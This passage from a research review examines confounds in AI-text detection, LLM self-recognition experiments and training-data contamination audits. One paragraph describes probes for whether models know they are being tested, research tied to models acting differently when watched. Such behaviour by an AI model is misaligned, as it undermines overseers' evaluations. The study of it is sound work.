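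*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), which introduces the SurpMark detector, offers a more direct comparison. It scores the same human answers from the Dolly dataset with two models: GPT-2 Large, which is probably too old to have been trained on them, and the newer Qwen-2-0.5B-Instruct. The answers scored as slightly more machine-like with the newer model, and detection was slightly better with the older one. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the models also differ in size, training and much else, so exposure to the answers during training may not be the cause.

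### Imitations of classic novelists

The largest reversals come from *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of style imitation. Its benchmark, StyloBench, uses the works of seven writers: Austen, Dickens, Dostoyevsky, Plato, Shaw, Swift and Twain. For each writer, the researchers trained three small models on up to 3,000 passages, then had them continue 1,000 other passages from the first 30 tokens. Seven detectors, all using GPT-J-6B as the scoring model, had to tell the continuations from the originals.

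Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of alternative versions, had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT texts. On the literary imitations, it averaged 0.33 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.18 for Phi-4 and 0.09 for Qwen3-4B. An AUROC of 0.09 means that the detector rates the novelist's own text as more machine-like than the imitation in 91% of pairs.

Gao and colleagues call their explanation the feature-inversion trap. In GPT-2's internal activations, they found a direction along which AI text lies on one side of human text in ordinary writing and on the other side in the imitations. Across 45 subsets of the data, the gap along this direction predicted how well each detector did. They then shuffled the words, which destroys the meaning, and selected shuffled texts from the two ends of the direction. The detectors still told these apart, but stayed near chance when the split was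 random. They interpret this to mean that detectors rely on human writing being more varied. A measure of variety in word use was higher for people than for AI in a sample of news texts (10.0 against 6.6), but higher for AI in a sample of Austen and her imitations (13.1 against 12.0).

The rival explanation is that GPT-J has memorized the classics and so assigns the original passages too high a probability. The StyloBench passages come from Project Gutenberg, and GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which includes a large collection of Project Gutenberg books. Gao and colleagues don't test this explanation, either by adding unpublished fiction or by repeating the experiment with a scoring model that hasn't seen the books, so any role for memorization is an inference.

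Some of the results fit the memorization explanation well. The reversal is strongest for Austen, whose few novels exist in many copies. On her passages, plain log-probability has an AUROC of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.02 for the three generators. On little-known blog posts from 2004, where heavy memorization is less likely, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.5 for all four generators. But those generators were large chat models that had only a few posts to imitate, so the comparison varies the generation setup as well as the likely degree of memorization.

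Memorization can't be the whole explanation, however. Plain log-probability has an AUROC of 0.53 on Dostoyevsky's passages against Llama's imitations and 0.12 against Qwen's. GPT-J scores the same human passages for all three literary generators, so its memorization of them doesn't vary, and the difference must come from the imitations.

The way the models generated text may also matter. The literary generators were base models without chat training, sampled at a temperature of 1, which tends to produce more improbable words than a chatbot would choose. In the ordinary comparison texts, one generator caused a reversal without imitating any author. On Wikipedia articles, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.85 for ChatGPT but only 0.26 for BLOOMz. Improbable AI text probably causes much of the reversal, and memorization probably makes it worse for authors such as Austen. StyloBench therefore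 can't isolate the effect of memorization.

### Do trained detectors remember their training texts?

The way companies lower false positive rates makes it a real possibility that a trained detector recognizes human texts from its own training set. Pangram says on its website that it searches large datasets for human texts that its model wrongly flags as AI, adds them to the training set, retrains the model and repeats the cycle several times. This is a sensible way to teach a detector about hard cases, but a tester who later takes human texts from the same public datasets may be testing Pangram on errors it has already corrected.

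*Scanning for Pangram errors* tested whether Pangram avoids false positives on old books by memorizing them. If so, it should make many errors on old books it has never seen. The blogger bought 45 forgotten books and magazines with no e-book on Amazon and no copy on archive.org, scanned them and submitted all 2.9 million words. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and labeled one "AI" and three "AI-assisted", all because of text that the scanning software had invented.

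Pangram made no real errors on 8,029 segments, so its true error rate is probably below about 1 in 2,700 if the segments are independent. They come from only 45 publications, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result makes it unlikely that Pangram depends on having memorized individual texts. It doesn't rule out that Pangram has learned to classify old-fashioned prose as human, which would help on any old book, whether or not it was in the training data, but not on a new one.

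In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) trained two detectors on scientific texts, first with a random split between training and test data, then with a split that kept near-duplicates on the same side. If the detectors had relied on remembering duplicates, the second split should have lowered their scores. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, fell by only 0.005 and 0.006, so duplicates, at least, contributed little. The first detector scored so close to 1 that memory could hardly have raised its score, but the second scored 0.88, which left plenty of room for memory to help.

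Private texts are a better check than public ones because a company is less likely to have trained on them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before the release of ChatGPT. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted low-confidence ones, and Pangram's was also much higher when they counted "mixed" verdicts.

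### False positive rates of commercial detectors

Published false positive rates are low, but many were measured on human texts that the detector could have trained on. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from public sources: Project Gutenberg novels, CC-News articles, blogs, résumés, and Amazon and Yelp reviews. Depending on the genre, Pangram wrongly flagged 0 to 0.8% of the passages, Originality.ai 0 to 2.2%, and GPTZero 0 to 2.4%. An older open-source detector built on RoBERTa wrongly flagged 31% to 78%.

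These rates also make the detectors look better than they would in ordinary use, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that best separated the human and AI texts in the test itself. A customer can't do this without already knowing which texts are AI-written. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026, using each detector's default verdict. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, which were written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 19 passages, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. When AI imitated a particular author, though, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai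 18%.

GPTZero's result is relevant to memorization because the detector relies on perplexity, and language models have probably trained on many of the passages, which were public work by established writers. Public availability alone was not enough to produce false positives. Either the models didn't memorize the passages strongly enough to matter, or GPTZero somehow corrects for memorization.

In the test by Jabarian and Imas, Originality.ai gave 99.75% of the novel excerpts an AI score below 0.0032, which means it classified them as almost certainly human. Yet it flagged 10% of the more recent fiction in Epoch AI's test. The detector may have memorized the novels, since Gutenberg novels are a more obvious choice for its training set than recent short stories. But the novels are also older in style, and the two tests probably used different versions of the detector. Desai and colleagues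 also found that false positive rates rise on newer text, though undisclosed AI use could be another cause there.

A simple precaution is to compare the test material with what is known about each detector's training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) excludes a test set for any detector trained on it but keeps it for the others. This comparison is rarely possible for closed commercial detectors.

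### Line breaks, leftover prompts and other shortcuts

A detector can do very well on an old benchmark and badly on new texts because it has learned only how the benchmark's makers formatted their files, though the same results could suggest that it memorized the benchmark. Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of scientific texts and found that human abstracts from arXiv still had their original line breaks, about every 76 characters, while AI abstracts were mostly long unbroken lines. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the AI ones, so searching for a double space would classify 99% of those abstracts correctly.

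To test whether detectors rely on line breaks, researchers added human-style breaks to AI abstracts without changing a word. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the AI style. For a public detector released with the HC3 dataset, the human-style breaks reversed 42% to 58% of its correct "AI" verdicts, beyond those the control reversed. In a collection where the AI texts had the line breaks and the human texts didn't, the effect went in the opposite direction.

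RoBERTa scored above 0.99 on the arXiv collections it had trained on, but only 0.33 on four collections without the formatting difference, the same score it would get by giving every text the same label. Removing the formatting before training raised the 0.33 to 0.65. Another model, DeBERTa, discards line breaks when it converts text to tokens, so it could not use the formatting difference and scored only between 0.69 and 0.77 on the arXiv collections. A tester who saw only the scores could easily conclude that RoBERTa had memorized the abstracts and DeBERTa had not.

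Formatting can also hide memorization. If a scoring model has memorized an abstract from a web page without line breaks, it will give each unexpected break a low probability, and the abstract will look less memorized than it is. Binoculars scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on the arXiv abstracts and between 0.80 and 0.92 on peer reviews from the same three benchmarks. Abstracts exist in many more copies than peer reviews, so memorization might explain the gap, and the line breaks might have made the gap smaller. Voznyuk and Grabovoy didn't investigate this, and the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

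Data cleaning can also leave traces in the texts. In the Kazakh benchmark of *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, only the human texts contain placeholders for deleted email addresses and phone numbers, so a trained detector could learn to use them to identify human text.

The most common trace in AI texts is the chatbot's own introduction. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined DetectRL, a benchmark with texts from four chatbots. About 95% of the texts by Claude-instant began with "Here is" or something similar, and 98.5% contained an introduction, a refusal or a similar leftover. A RoBERTa detector trained on these texts classified 99.9% of the test texts correctly. When they put "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human texts, the detector labeled 492 of them AI-written. After they cleaned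 the training data, adding the same sentence caused only 16 such errors.

A detector that relies on such phrases can score well whether or not it has seen the human texts before, so its score gives no information about memory. But the shortcut doesn't always replace real learning. On other kinds of text and other chatbots, the detector trained on uncleaned abstracts did about as well as the one trained on cleaned abstracts (AUROC 0.88 versus 0.85).

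A text's source can be enough to reveal whether a human or an AI wrote it. In a Russian collection of 1,882 documents, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) found that the source's name alone separated human from AI texts with a median AUROC of 1.0. Detectors don't see that name, but they may recognize a source by its layout. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that false positives cluster on particular websites, and suggests that the detector reacts to the sites' templates. If such a site is also a common source of training data, the false positives will look just like an effect of memorization until someone removes the template and reruns the detector.

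## Judging whether a self-recognition result is self-knowledge

A model can pass a self-recognition test without knowing anything about itself. Suppose it has to tell its own summary of a news article from a journalist's. It may identify its summary by knowing how it tends to write. But it could also guess that the longer summary is its own, or choose the one it can predict more easily. Or it could rule out the journalist's summary because it recognizes the text from its training data.

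A model that recognizes its own text shows self-knowledge only if it relies on knowledge of its own style. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) similarly distinguishes "true" self-recognition from the ability to find any consistent difference between two sets of texts, or to judge how closely a text resembles the human writing in a model's training data. These explanations predict different results when the tester changes the comparison texts.

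| Why the model passes | With unseen human texts | With texts by other AI models |
|---|---|---|
| It knows its own style | still passes | still passes, if the other models write differently |
| It can tell AI writing from human writing | still passes | fails |
| Its texts are longer | passes if they are still longer | passes if they are still longer |
| It finds its own texts easier to predict | still passes | passes if they are still easier to predict |
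| It has seen the human texts | fails | fails, unless it has seen the new texts too |

### Pairs, single texts and continuations

Two studies from 2024 introduced the designs that most later tests use. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models summarize articles and then pick their own summary from a pair. Several models did better than chance without training for the task, including the small Llama 2 7B chat model. The study mainly tested whether models that recognize their own texts also rate them more highly. In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Rudolf Laine and colleagues gave models the opening of a text, had them continue it, and asked which continuation was theirs. Several larger models could do this, but Llama 2 7B chat couldn't.

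Ackerman and Panickssery (Nina, not Arjun) used both tasks. For summaries, they took human texts from three public collections: CNN/DailyMail (news articles with highlights of three or four short sentences), XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries) and Dolly (human answers to questions about Wikipedia articles). For continuations, they used the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) by Laine and colleagues, which draws on Reddit, the EU AI Act and other sources. A model released in 2024 could have trained on most of this material.

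In paired presentation, the model gets two texts labeled 1 and 2, along with the article and the original instructions, and has to pick the one it wrote. It gets each pair in both orders, so a general preference for "1" cancels out. In single presentation, it gets one text and answers whether it wrote it, but the scoring still uses pairs. A pair counts as correct if the probability of "Yes" is higher after the model's own text than after the other one, so a general bias toward "No" can't lower the result. However, an accuracy of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the model's answers are correct. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.3 after the model's summary and 0.2 after the journalist's, the model would answer "No" to both, and the pair would still count as correct.

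### Llama 3 and its own writing

The model in these experiments was the chat version of Llama 3 8B. In the paired test, it could at first distinguish its texts from human ones in all four collections, and from other AI models' texts in three. Much of this ability came from using length as a cue, since its texts were longer than the human ones in every collection except Dolly. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its texts from those of other chat models. It could still distinguish them from human texts, though mostly less well than before. It improved on Dolly, where the human answers had been longer and the length cue had been misleading.

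Length is not clearly a confound. The chat model correctly associated longer texts with its own writing, and Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that this may be real knowledge about how it writes. A person who knows that they write long emails could also use length to recognize them. But length only helps when the other writer's texts are shorter, so a score that depends on it is weak evidence of how the model would do against a different writer.

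The table gives the results for single presentation, in which the base model was also tested. A base model has been trained only to continue text and hasn't had the post-training that turns it into a chatbot. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the chat model's own text had a lower perplexity than the human text.

| Human texts | Chat model | Base model | Own text more predictable |
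|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
| XSum | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The published p-values correspond to about 400 pairs per collection, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points. The chat model's result on Dolly and all four of the base model's results are therefore indistinguishable from guessing. The chat model's other three results are only slightly above chance.

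The last column also shows how well the chat model could have done by always claiming the more predictable text as its own. On SAD it would have scored 99%, compared with its actual 65.8%. The researchers also checked whether the model claimed its own text more confidently when that text was much more predictable than the other one in the pair. Against human texts, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.06, and no comparison with any writer gave more than 0.16. The model doesn't seem to use perplexity much.

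On XSum, the model's own summary was more predictable in only 54% of pairs. Ardoin and colleagues found that BBC summaries written by the closely related Llama 3.1 8B were nearly always more predictable to that model when it was given the article, but not otherwise. The 54% figure therefore suggests that Ackerman and Panickssery calculated perplexity without the article, although the model could read the article when it made its judgment. If so, the model may have judged how well each summary followed from the article, and this would barely show up in the correlations.

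The perplexities also limit how much memorization can explain. The model scored highest on SAD, yet it can have memorized very few of the human continuations there. If it had memorized them, it would have found them about as predictable as its own text, but its own text was more predictable in 99% of pairs. The order of the scores across the four collections is weak evidence for anything, because the collections differ in so many ways. The low score on Dolly, the lowest of the four, would still fit an effect of familiarity, since Dolly's human answers were published in 2023 and are less likely to be in the training data than the much older news summaries.

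Familiarity with a kind of writing is harder to rule out than memory of the exact words. When the researchers showed the model a news item about lawsuits over the 2024 US presidential election and asked who wrote it, the model answered that it was probably a journalist, perhaps at the New York Times, CNN or NPR. The model can't have memorized the item, which is newer than the model, but it recognized the genre. In a self-recognition test, that would be enough for the model to answer correctly that it didn't write the text.

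Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for this self-recognition inside the model. They took 290 pairs that the chat model had classified correctly and averaged the difference between its activations for its own texts and for the human ones. This gave them a vector, or direction in the model's internal state. When they added the vector with enough strength at the right layer, the model labeled every text as its own. When they removed it, the share of texts labeled that way fell from about 50% to under 30%.

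The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technically complex. This fits the idea that the chat model responds to the style that post-training gave it. It is also evidence that the model doesn't rely mainly on memory of the human texts, since cheerfulness has little to do with whether a text was in the training data. But removing the vector reduced false claims of authorship as well as true ones. The vector clearly influences whether the model says "I wrote this", but it is less clear what activates the vector in an ordinary test.

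### Does the base model's failure rule out familiarity?

The main argument against familiarity as the explanation is that the base model scores about 50%. The chat model was built from the base model, so it is no more familiar with the human texts from pretraining. If that familiarity were enough to pass, the base model should do as well as the chat model. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model most likely relies on experience it gained with its own outputs during post-training.

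This assumes that the base model could use its familiarity with a text when asked whether it wrote it. To do that, the model must find the human text familiar, interpret "you" in the question as referring to itself, and infer that a familiar text is probably someone else's. A base model has only learned to continue documents. If a news summary is followed by "Did you write this?", the document might well be an interview with the journalist, in which case the natural next word is "Yes". The model could therefore have memorized every human text in the test and still score 50% or less.

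The same experiments show that the base model can detect a difference between texts without using it correctly to identify its own. In the paired test, it detected that the two sets of texts differed in length but mistakenly attributed the longer ones to someone else. Its activations along the self-recognition vector were also higher for self-written texts than for others, as in the chat model. The answers followed the activations only in the chat model, and even there the correlations on SAD were weak, at 0.11 for its own texts and 0.13 for the others. The base model could likewise register familiarity without using it in its answers.

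Chat models can have this problem too. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three chat models with 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked each model whether it had written the text. Qwen3 distinguished its own texts from human ones with 46% accuracy, Llama 3.1 with 45%, and a DeepSeek model with 64%. The researchers then classified the texts using the last layer's activations instead of the models' answers. From labeled examples, they found the directions that best captured each model's own texts and those that best captured the human texts, then assigned each new text to the group that fitted it better. When they edited the activations to produce the matching answer, accuracy rose to 99.5% for Qwen3, 67% for Llama and 98% for the DeepSeek model.

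Zhou and colleagues interpret this as an awareness of authorship that gets lost when the model converts its activations into words. A simpler interpretation is that the model lacked the information the labeled examples gave the method, which was which group of texts was the model's own. In that case, the activations differ between the two groups, but nothing in them marks either group as the model's own. Either way, a model's failure to answer correctly doesn't show that its activations lack information that separates the two groups.

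Base models also do badly on other questions about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern of a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The base models had so many false positives that none did better than chance overall.

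The comparison between the base and chat models therefore shows that post-training matters, but not why. The chat model might pass because post-training gave it experience with its own outputs, or only because post-training taught it to answer questions addressed to it, which let it use a familiarity that the base model already had. A fairer test would give the base model several labeled examples before each question, so it could work out what the labels mean without having to understand "you".

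### What the BBC classifier might be reading

Ardoin and colleagues avoid the problem of questioning the model because their method never asks it anything. They took 8,192 articles of at most 2,048 characters each, along with the BBC's summaries, from XL-Sum, a public collection. In the prompt condition, the model's input included the article and the instructions before the summary. The table gives AUROCs.

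| Model | Perplexity, with prompt | Perplexity, without prompt | Classifier, without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.997 | 0.323 | 0.9999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.992 | 0.479 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.971 | 0.523 | 0.986 |

If Ministral's 0.323 comes from overlap with its training data, the result with the prompt limits how strong the effect could be. A summary that Ministral had memorized should be about as predictable as its own summary, even when the article comes first. If a share m of the BBC summaries tied with the model's own in this way, the AUROC could be at most 1 − m/2. The measured value with the prompt is 0.9971, so Ministral can have memorized at most about 0.6% of the summaries. Any familiarity behind the reversal must be much weaker than verbatim memorization.

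Ministral's own summaries could also cause the reversal if they contain more names and figures than the BBC's, because names and figures are easy to predict with the article at hand and hard without it. Calculating the perplexity of the same summaries with one of the Llama models would be a simple check. If Ministral's summaries are also harder for Llama to predict than the BBC's, the cause is probably in the summaries. If they are harder only for Ministral, an overlap in its training data becomes more likely.

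The classifier raises a different problem. It averages the model's activations over all the tokens of a summary, at one layer near the middle of the network. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighted sum of these averages that best separates labeled human summaries from labeled model summaries. The method will use any difference that separates the two groups, whether that is a sign of authorship or, if the activations contain it, familiarity.

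A model's internal representations can probably contain a signal that it saw a text in training. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes an earlier method, DICE, which trained matched pairs of models with and without leaked test questions and then detected the leak from their internal representations. This only shows that such a signal is possible, because deliberate training on test questions probably leaves a stronger trace than a BBC summary in a huge pretraining collection.

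The high scores of the Llama classifiers suggest that strong familiarity isn't necessary, but weak familiarity is harder to exclude. An AUROC near 0.5 shows only that, on average, the summaries were about as predictable to the Llama models as their own, so the models could still have seen them before.

Ardoin and colleagues checked whether topic could explain their result. Classifiers trained on one area of news also worked well on others, so they don't depend much on topic. But the BBC's house style and the model's familiarity with the BBC's website would carry over between areas just as well as a real sign of authorship.

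The same problem has arisen with linear classifiers trained on activations to find out whether models know when they are being tested. Devbunova (2026) points out in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that test questions usually have a typical test format, while ordinary requests are more conversational. When Devbunova gave prompts of one kind the format of the other, the classifiers no longer generalized, because they had relied heavily on format. The BBC classifier has not had a comparable test to separate human authorship from the BBC's style and the model's familiarity with it.

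Perhaps the most likely explanation for the near-perfect scores is that AI summaries generally differ from BBC summaries. The experiment doesn't include summaries by other AI models, so we can't tell whether the model recognized its own writing or just this difference. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that including such summaries would make the task much harder. Their method distinguished Qwen3's texts from human texts with 99.5% accuracy and from ChatGPT's with 94%, but from the DeepSeek model's with only 74% and from Llama's with 66%. The drop gives some idea of how much of a high score against human texts may be unrelated to the model's own identity.

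One could test whether familiarity plays a part by applying the trained classifier to BBC summaries published after the model's training cutoff. These would have much the same house style but couldn't be in the pretraining data. If the classifier still labeled them "human", memory of the old summaries would be an unlikely explanation. Ardoin and colleagues collected news articles from after the models' cutoffs, but the 0.9999 result comes from XL-Sum alone.

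### When the other texts are also by AI

The ten models did poorly in the test by Bai and colleagues, which has no human texts. On the yes/no question, they averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500, both below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "No". When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

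An accuracy below 90% doesn't prove that a model can't recognize its own texts. Suppose a model sees 1,000 texts, of which it wrote 100, and answers "Yes" to 40 of its own and 180 of the other 900. Its accuracy is only 76%, but it answers "Yes" twice as often for its own texts as for the others, which it couldn't do consistently by guessing. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its own texts it finds with how often its "Yes" answers are correct, is 0.25. All ten models in the study scored below 0.30, so the results are compatible with a weak ability of this kind. The pairwise scoring that Ackerman and Panickssery used would detect it.

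Some of the failures also had little to do with style. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "Yes". In one explanation, GPT-5 leaned toward "No" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the premise that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet. GLM, by contrast, claimed authorship of nearly half of all the texts. These answers depend on caution or on information about the model in its training data, so they are a poor measure of whether it can recognize its own writing. The ten models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

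Even so, the negative result agrees with the finding that Llama 3, when all texts had the same length, could still tell its texts from human ones but hardly from those of other chat models. Both findings suggest that models that seem to recognize their own writing in tests with human texts may often be recognizing the style of an AI assistant. That would still be a kind of self-knowledge if the model also knows that it is an AI assistant, but much less specific than knowing its own style.

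### Examples before the question

A model that fails may not know which of two styles is its own. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Laine and colleagues' continuation test that can help detect this. The model first continues a text from its opening 128 characters. It later sees its own continuation next to the human original, labeled as the work of two unnamed writers. In one task, it says which of the two writers it is. In the other, it gets a new pair of texts and matches each one to the right writer. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tasks.

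The matching task requires no self-knowledge. The model only has to notice something that the two texts by the same writer have in common, and familiarity with the human texts would be enough for that. The other task also requires the model to know which style is its own. The benchmark combines the two tasks into one measure of self-recognition, but separate scores would be useful, because a model that does well only at matching would have found a difference between the writers without recognizing itself. The benchmark's human texts are public, so familiarity could help in either task, and a model that had memorized a source might even write the original continuation itself.

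The benchmark assumed a score of 100% for all humans after three people got every item right in a pilot study. The participants had written none of the texts, so they were presumably telling human writing from machine writing. The finding that most models fall far behind humans in self-awareness includes this assumed score and also covers abilities other than self-recognition, so it is not evidence that models failed the continuation test.

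### A word the model didn't choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes an experiment that uses no human comparison texts. Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He wrote the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually said it was an accident.

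When the model calls "bread" an accident, it could be judging perplexity. The word is an unlikely response to an unrelated sentence, and the model could work this out by rereading the conversation. To test this, Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 combinations of sentence and word, but added the activation pattern for the word to the model's internal state while it was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Lindsey also tried adding the pattern for a different word, to control for the disturbance itself. Adding the right pattern only after the word had appeared didn't have a similar effect.

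The timing matters because the visible conversation was the same in each case. The model must therefore have drawn on its internal state from before the word appeared, and not only on how plausible the word looked afterward. Memory of training texts can't explain the change either. This makes the experiment better evidence that the model can access its own states than any of the tests with summaries, although Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and that the injections are unlike anything that happens in normal use.

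But the experiment tests a different kind of self-knowledge. The model can compare one word with what it was about to output a moment earlier in the same conversation. In a new conversation, it no longer has the internal state that produced a summary, so it has to judge the summary from the text alone. A model could therefore detect that someone had inserted the word "bread" into its response and still be unable to recognize a summary it wrote the day before.

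## Searching the training data and testing what a model can recite

Several results would be easier to interpret if the researchers had checked whether the model had trained on the human texts. For example, Ardoin and colleagues suspected that Ministral had seen the BBC's summaries, but they don't report checking. A tester can search a model's training data for the texts if the developer has published it. Otherwise, the tester can give the model the opening of a text and see how much of the rest it produces. Both methods are contamination audits, which check whether test material was in a model's training data.

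### Searching an open corpus

Some developers publish their models' training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo and EleutherAI did for Pythia. These collections are too large to read through for every search. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The entries that begin with "an" are adjacent, so the engine can count them by finding the first and the last. Building the list for RedPajama, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one large server. A count then took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

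Testers can use public indexes instead of building their own. Infini-gram's documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists indexes of the training data of several OLMo 2 models, at about 4.6 trillion tokens each, and of the Pile and several web collections. The engine only finds matches that follow token boundaries, so a tester who cuts a text in the middle of a word may miss real copies. It is safer to tokenize the whole text once with the index's own tokenizer and then search for sequences of token IDs, which the engine also accepts.

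### Measuring the overlap

A common measure is the share of a text's short sequences that appear in the corpus. The tester looks up tokens 1 to 13, then tokens 2 to 14, and so on to the end:

η = (13-token sequences found at least once) / (all 13-token sequences in the text)

A text of 100 tokens has 100 − 13 + 1 = 88 13-token sequences. If the corpus contains 22 of them, the overlap is 22/88, or 25%. If counting each sequence takes 20 milliseconds, checking 1,000 texts of this length takes about half an hour.

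Whether 25% overlap counts as "seen" depends on the threshold. To collect unseen texts for a benchmark of membership tests, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) accepted only texts with less than 20% overlap, so it would have rejected this one. MIMIR allows up to 80%, so it could include the same text as unseen. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both thresholds and calls a text clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty from 80%. Its percentages aren't directly comparable because it looks up sequences of 50 characters instead of 13 tokens.

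The position of the matches also matters. A single shared passage of 34 tokens produces 22 overlapping 13-token matches (34 − 13 + 1 = 22), so if the 22 matches are consecutive, the text could be a new letter that quotes an old speech. If they are scattered over the whole text, it is more likely to be an edited copy.

Searching for sequences much shorter than 13 tokens would be useless. Liu and colleagues compared human texts with the Pile after removing documents that overlapped heavily with them. More than 90% of the tokens still followed a sequence of at least four tokens that also appears in the Pile. But the longest such match had a median length of only six tokens, so a match of 13 is unusual, at least in a corpus of that size.

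A strict threshold can leave a tester without any texts. Shi and colleagues left out arXiv papers because none of their candidates passed the filter.

### What exact matching gets wrong

One changed token can break as many as 13 sequences. If the corpus contains a copy of the 100-token text with two widely spaced changes, 26 of the 88 sequences no longer match. The overlap is then 70%, so the text counts as unseen under an 80% threshold. Six widely spaced changes reduce the overlap to 11%, below even the strict threshold, although 94 of the 100 tokens are still the same. A translation normally has no overlap, even if the model learned the content from it.

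Formatting can lower the measured overlap as much as editing can. The arXiv abstracts that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined have a line break about every 76 characters, or roughly every 19 tokens. If the corpus contains the same abstract without line breaks, a word-for-word copy gets an overlap of only about 35%, because the remaining sequences contain a break. The tester should therefore search for each text both with and without its line breaks.

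The search also counts matches that don't show that the model has seen the whole text. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, found 6,519 copies of the phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" in OLMo 2's training data. If phrases like this, copyright notices or cookie warnings make up much of a short text, they can push it over the threshold, so it makes sense to remove them before the search.

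Quotations are harder to handle. Liu and colleagues ask whether an identical sentence is contamination or just a quotation that would also occur in real use. In either case, a long quotation can affect a test of AI text detection, because memorized words can make even a new text look AI-written. A tester could keep such texts but report the overlap with and without the quotation.

If a model is closed, researchers can search an open web collection instead of its training data. Xu and colleagues' search engine, infini-gram mini, stores its index in less than half the space of the text, and its *API Endpoint* gives public access to it. The indexes cover the Pile, the web collection DCLM-baseline and three 2025 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Xu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the test entries in SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia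 articles, were contaminated. A match shows that a developer could easily have got the text, but not that a particular model trained on it. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the text, because developers also use books and other sources outside these collections.

### Asking a closed model to finish the text

A completion test works like the recitation experiment by Carlini and colleagues. The tester gives the model the opening of a text, often 40% to 60% of its words, and compares the model's continuation with the true ending. Exact match requires every word to be right. ROUGE-L is more lenient and measures the longest series of words that both versions contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the true ending is "before the rain had reached the old harbor" and the model writes "before the storm had reached the new harbor", six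 of the eight words match in order, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.75.

Guided completion, a method by Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu, gives the model the start of a text twice. One prompt names the text's dataset and asks for the ending as it appears there. The other asks only for a continuation. If the model comes closer to the true ending when the prompt names the dataset, it may be recalling text from that dataset. But the name also indicates what kind of text to write. For example, a prompt that identifies the text as a one-sentence BBC summary may improve the completion just because the model can imitate the BBC's style.

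Another approach is to hide single words that are hard to guess. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, use the small language model BERT to find up to ten very surprising words in a passage, such as "radar" in a sentence about people who sit still "with our radar humming". They hide these words one at a time, ask the closed model to fill each one in, and count the passage as memorized if the model gets at least two right.

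The hidden-word method was tested on 8,000 passages, about half from popular books and half from books published after the models' training cutoffs. For GPT-4, 82% of the passages it flagged came from the popular books, compared with 57% for ordinary completion and 50% for guessing. The method identified 62% of the popular passages for GPT-4, but 12% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for Llama 2 70B, so it works much better on models that memorize more.

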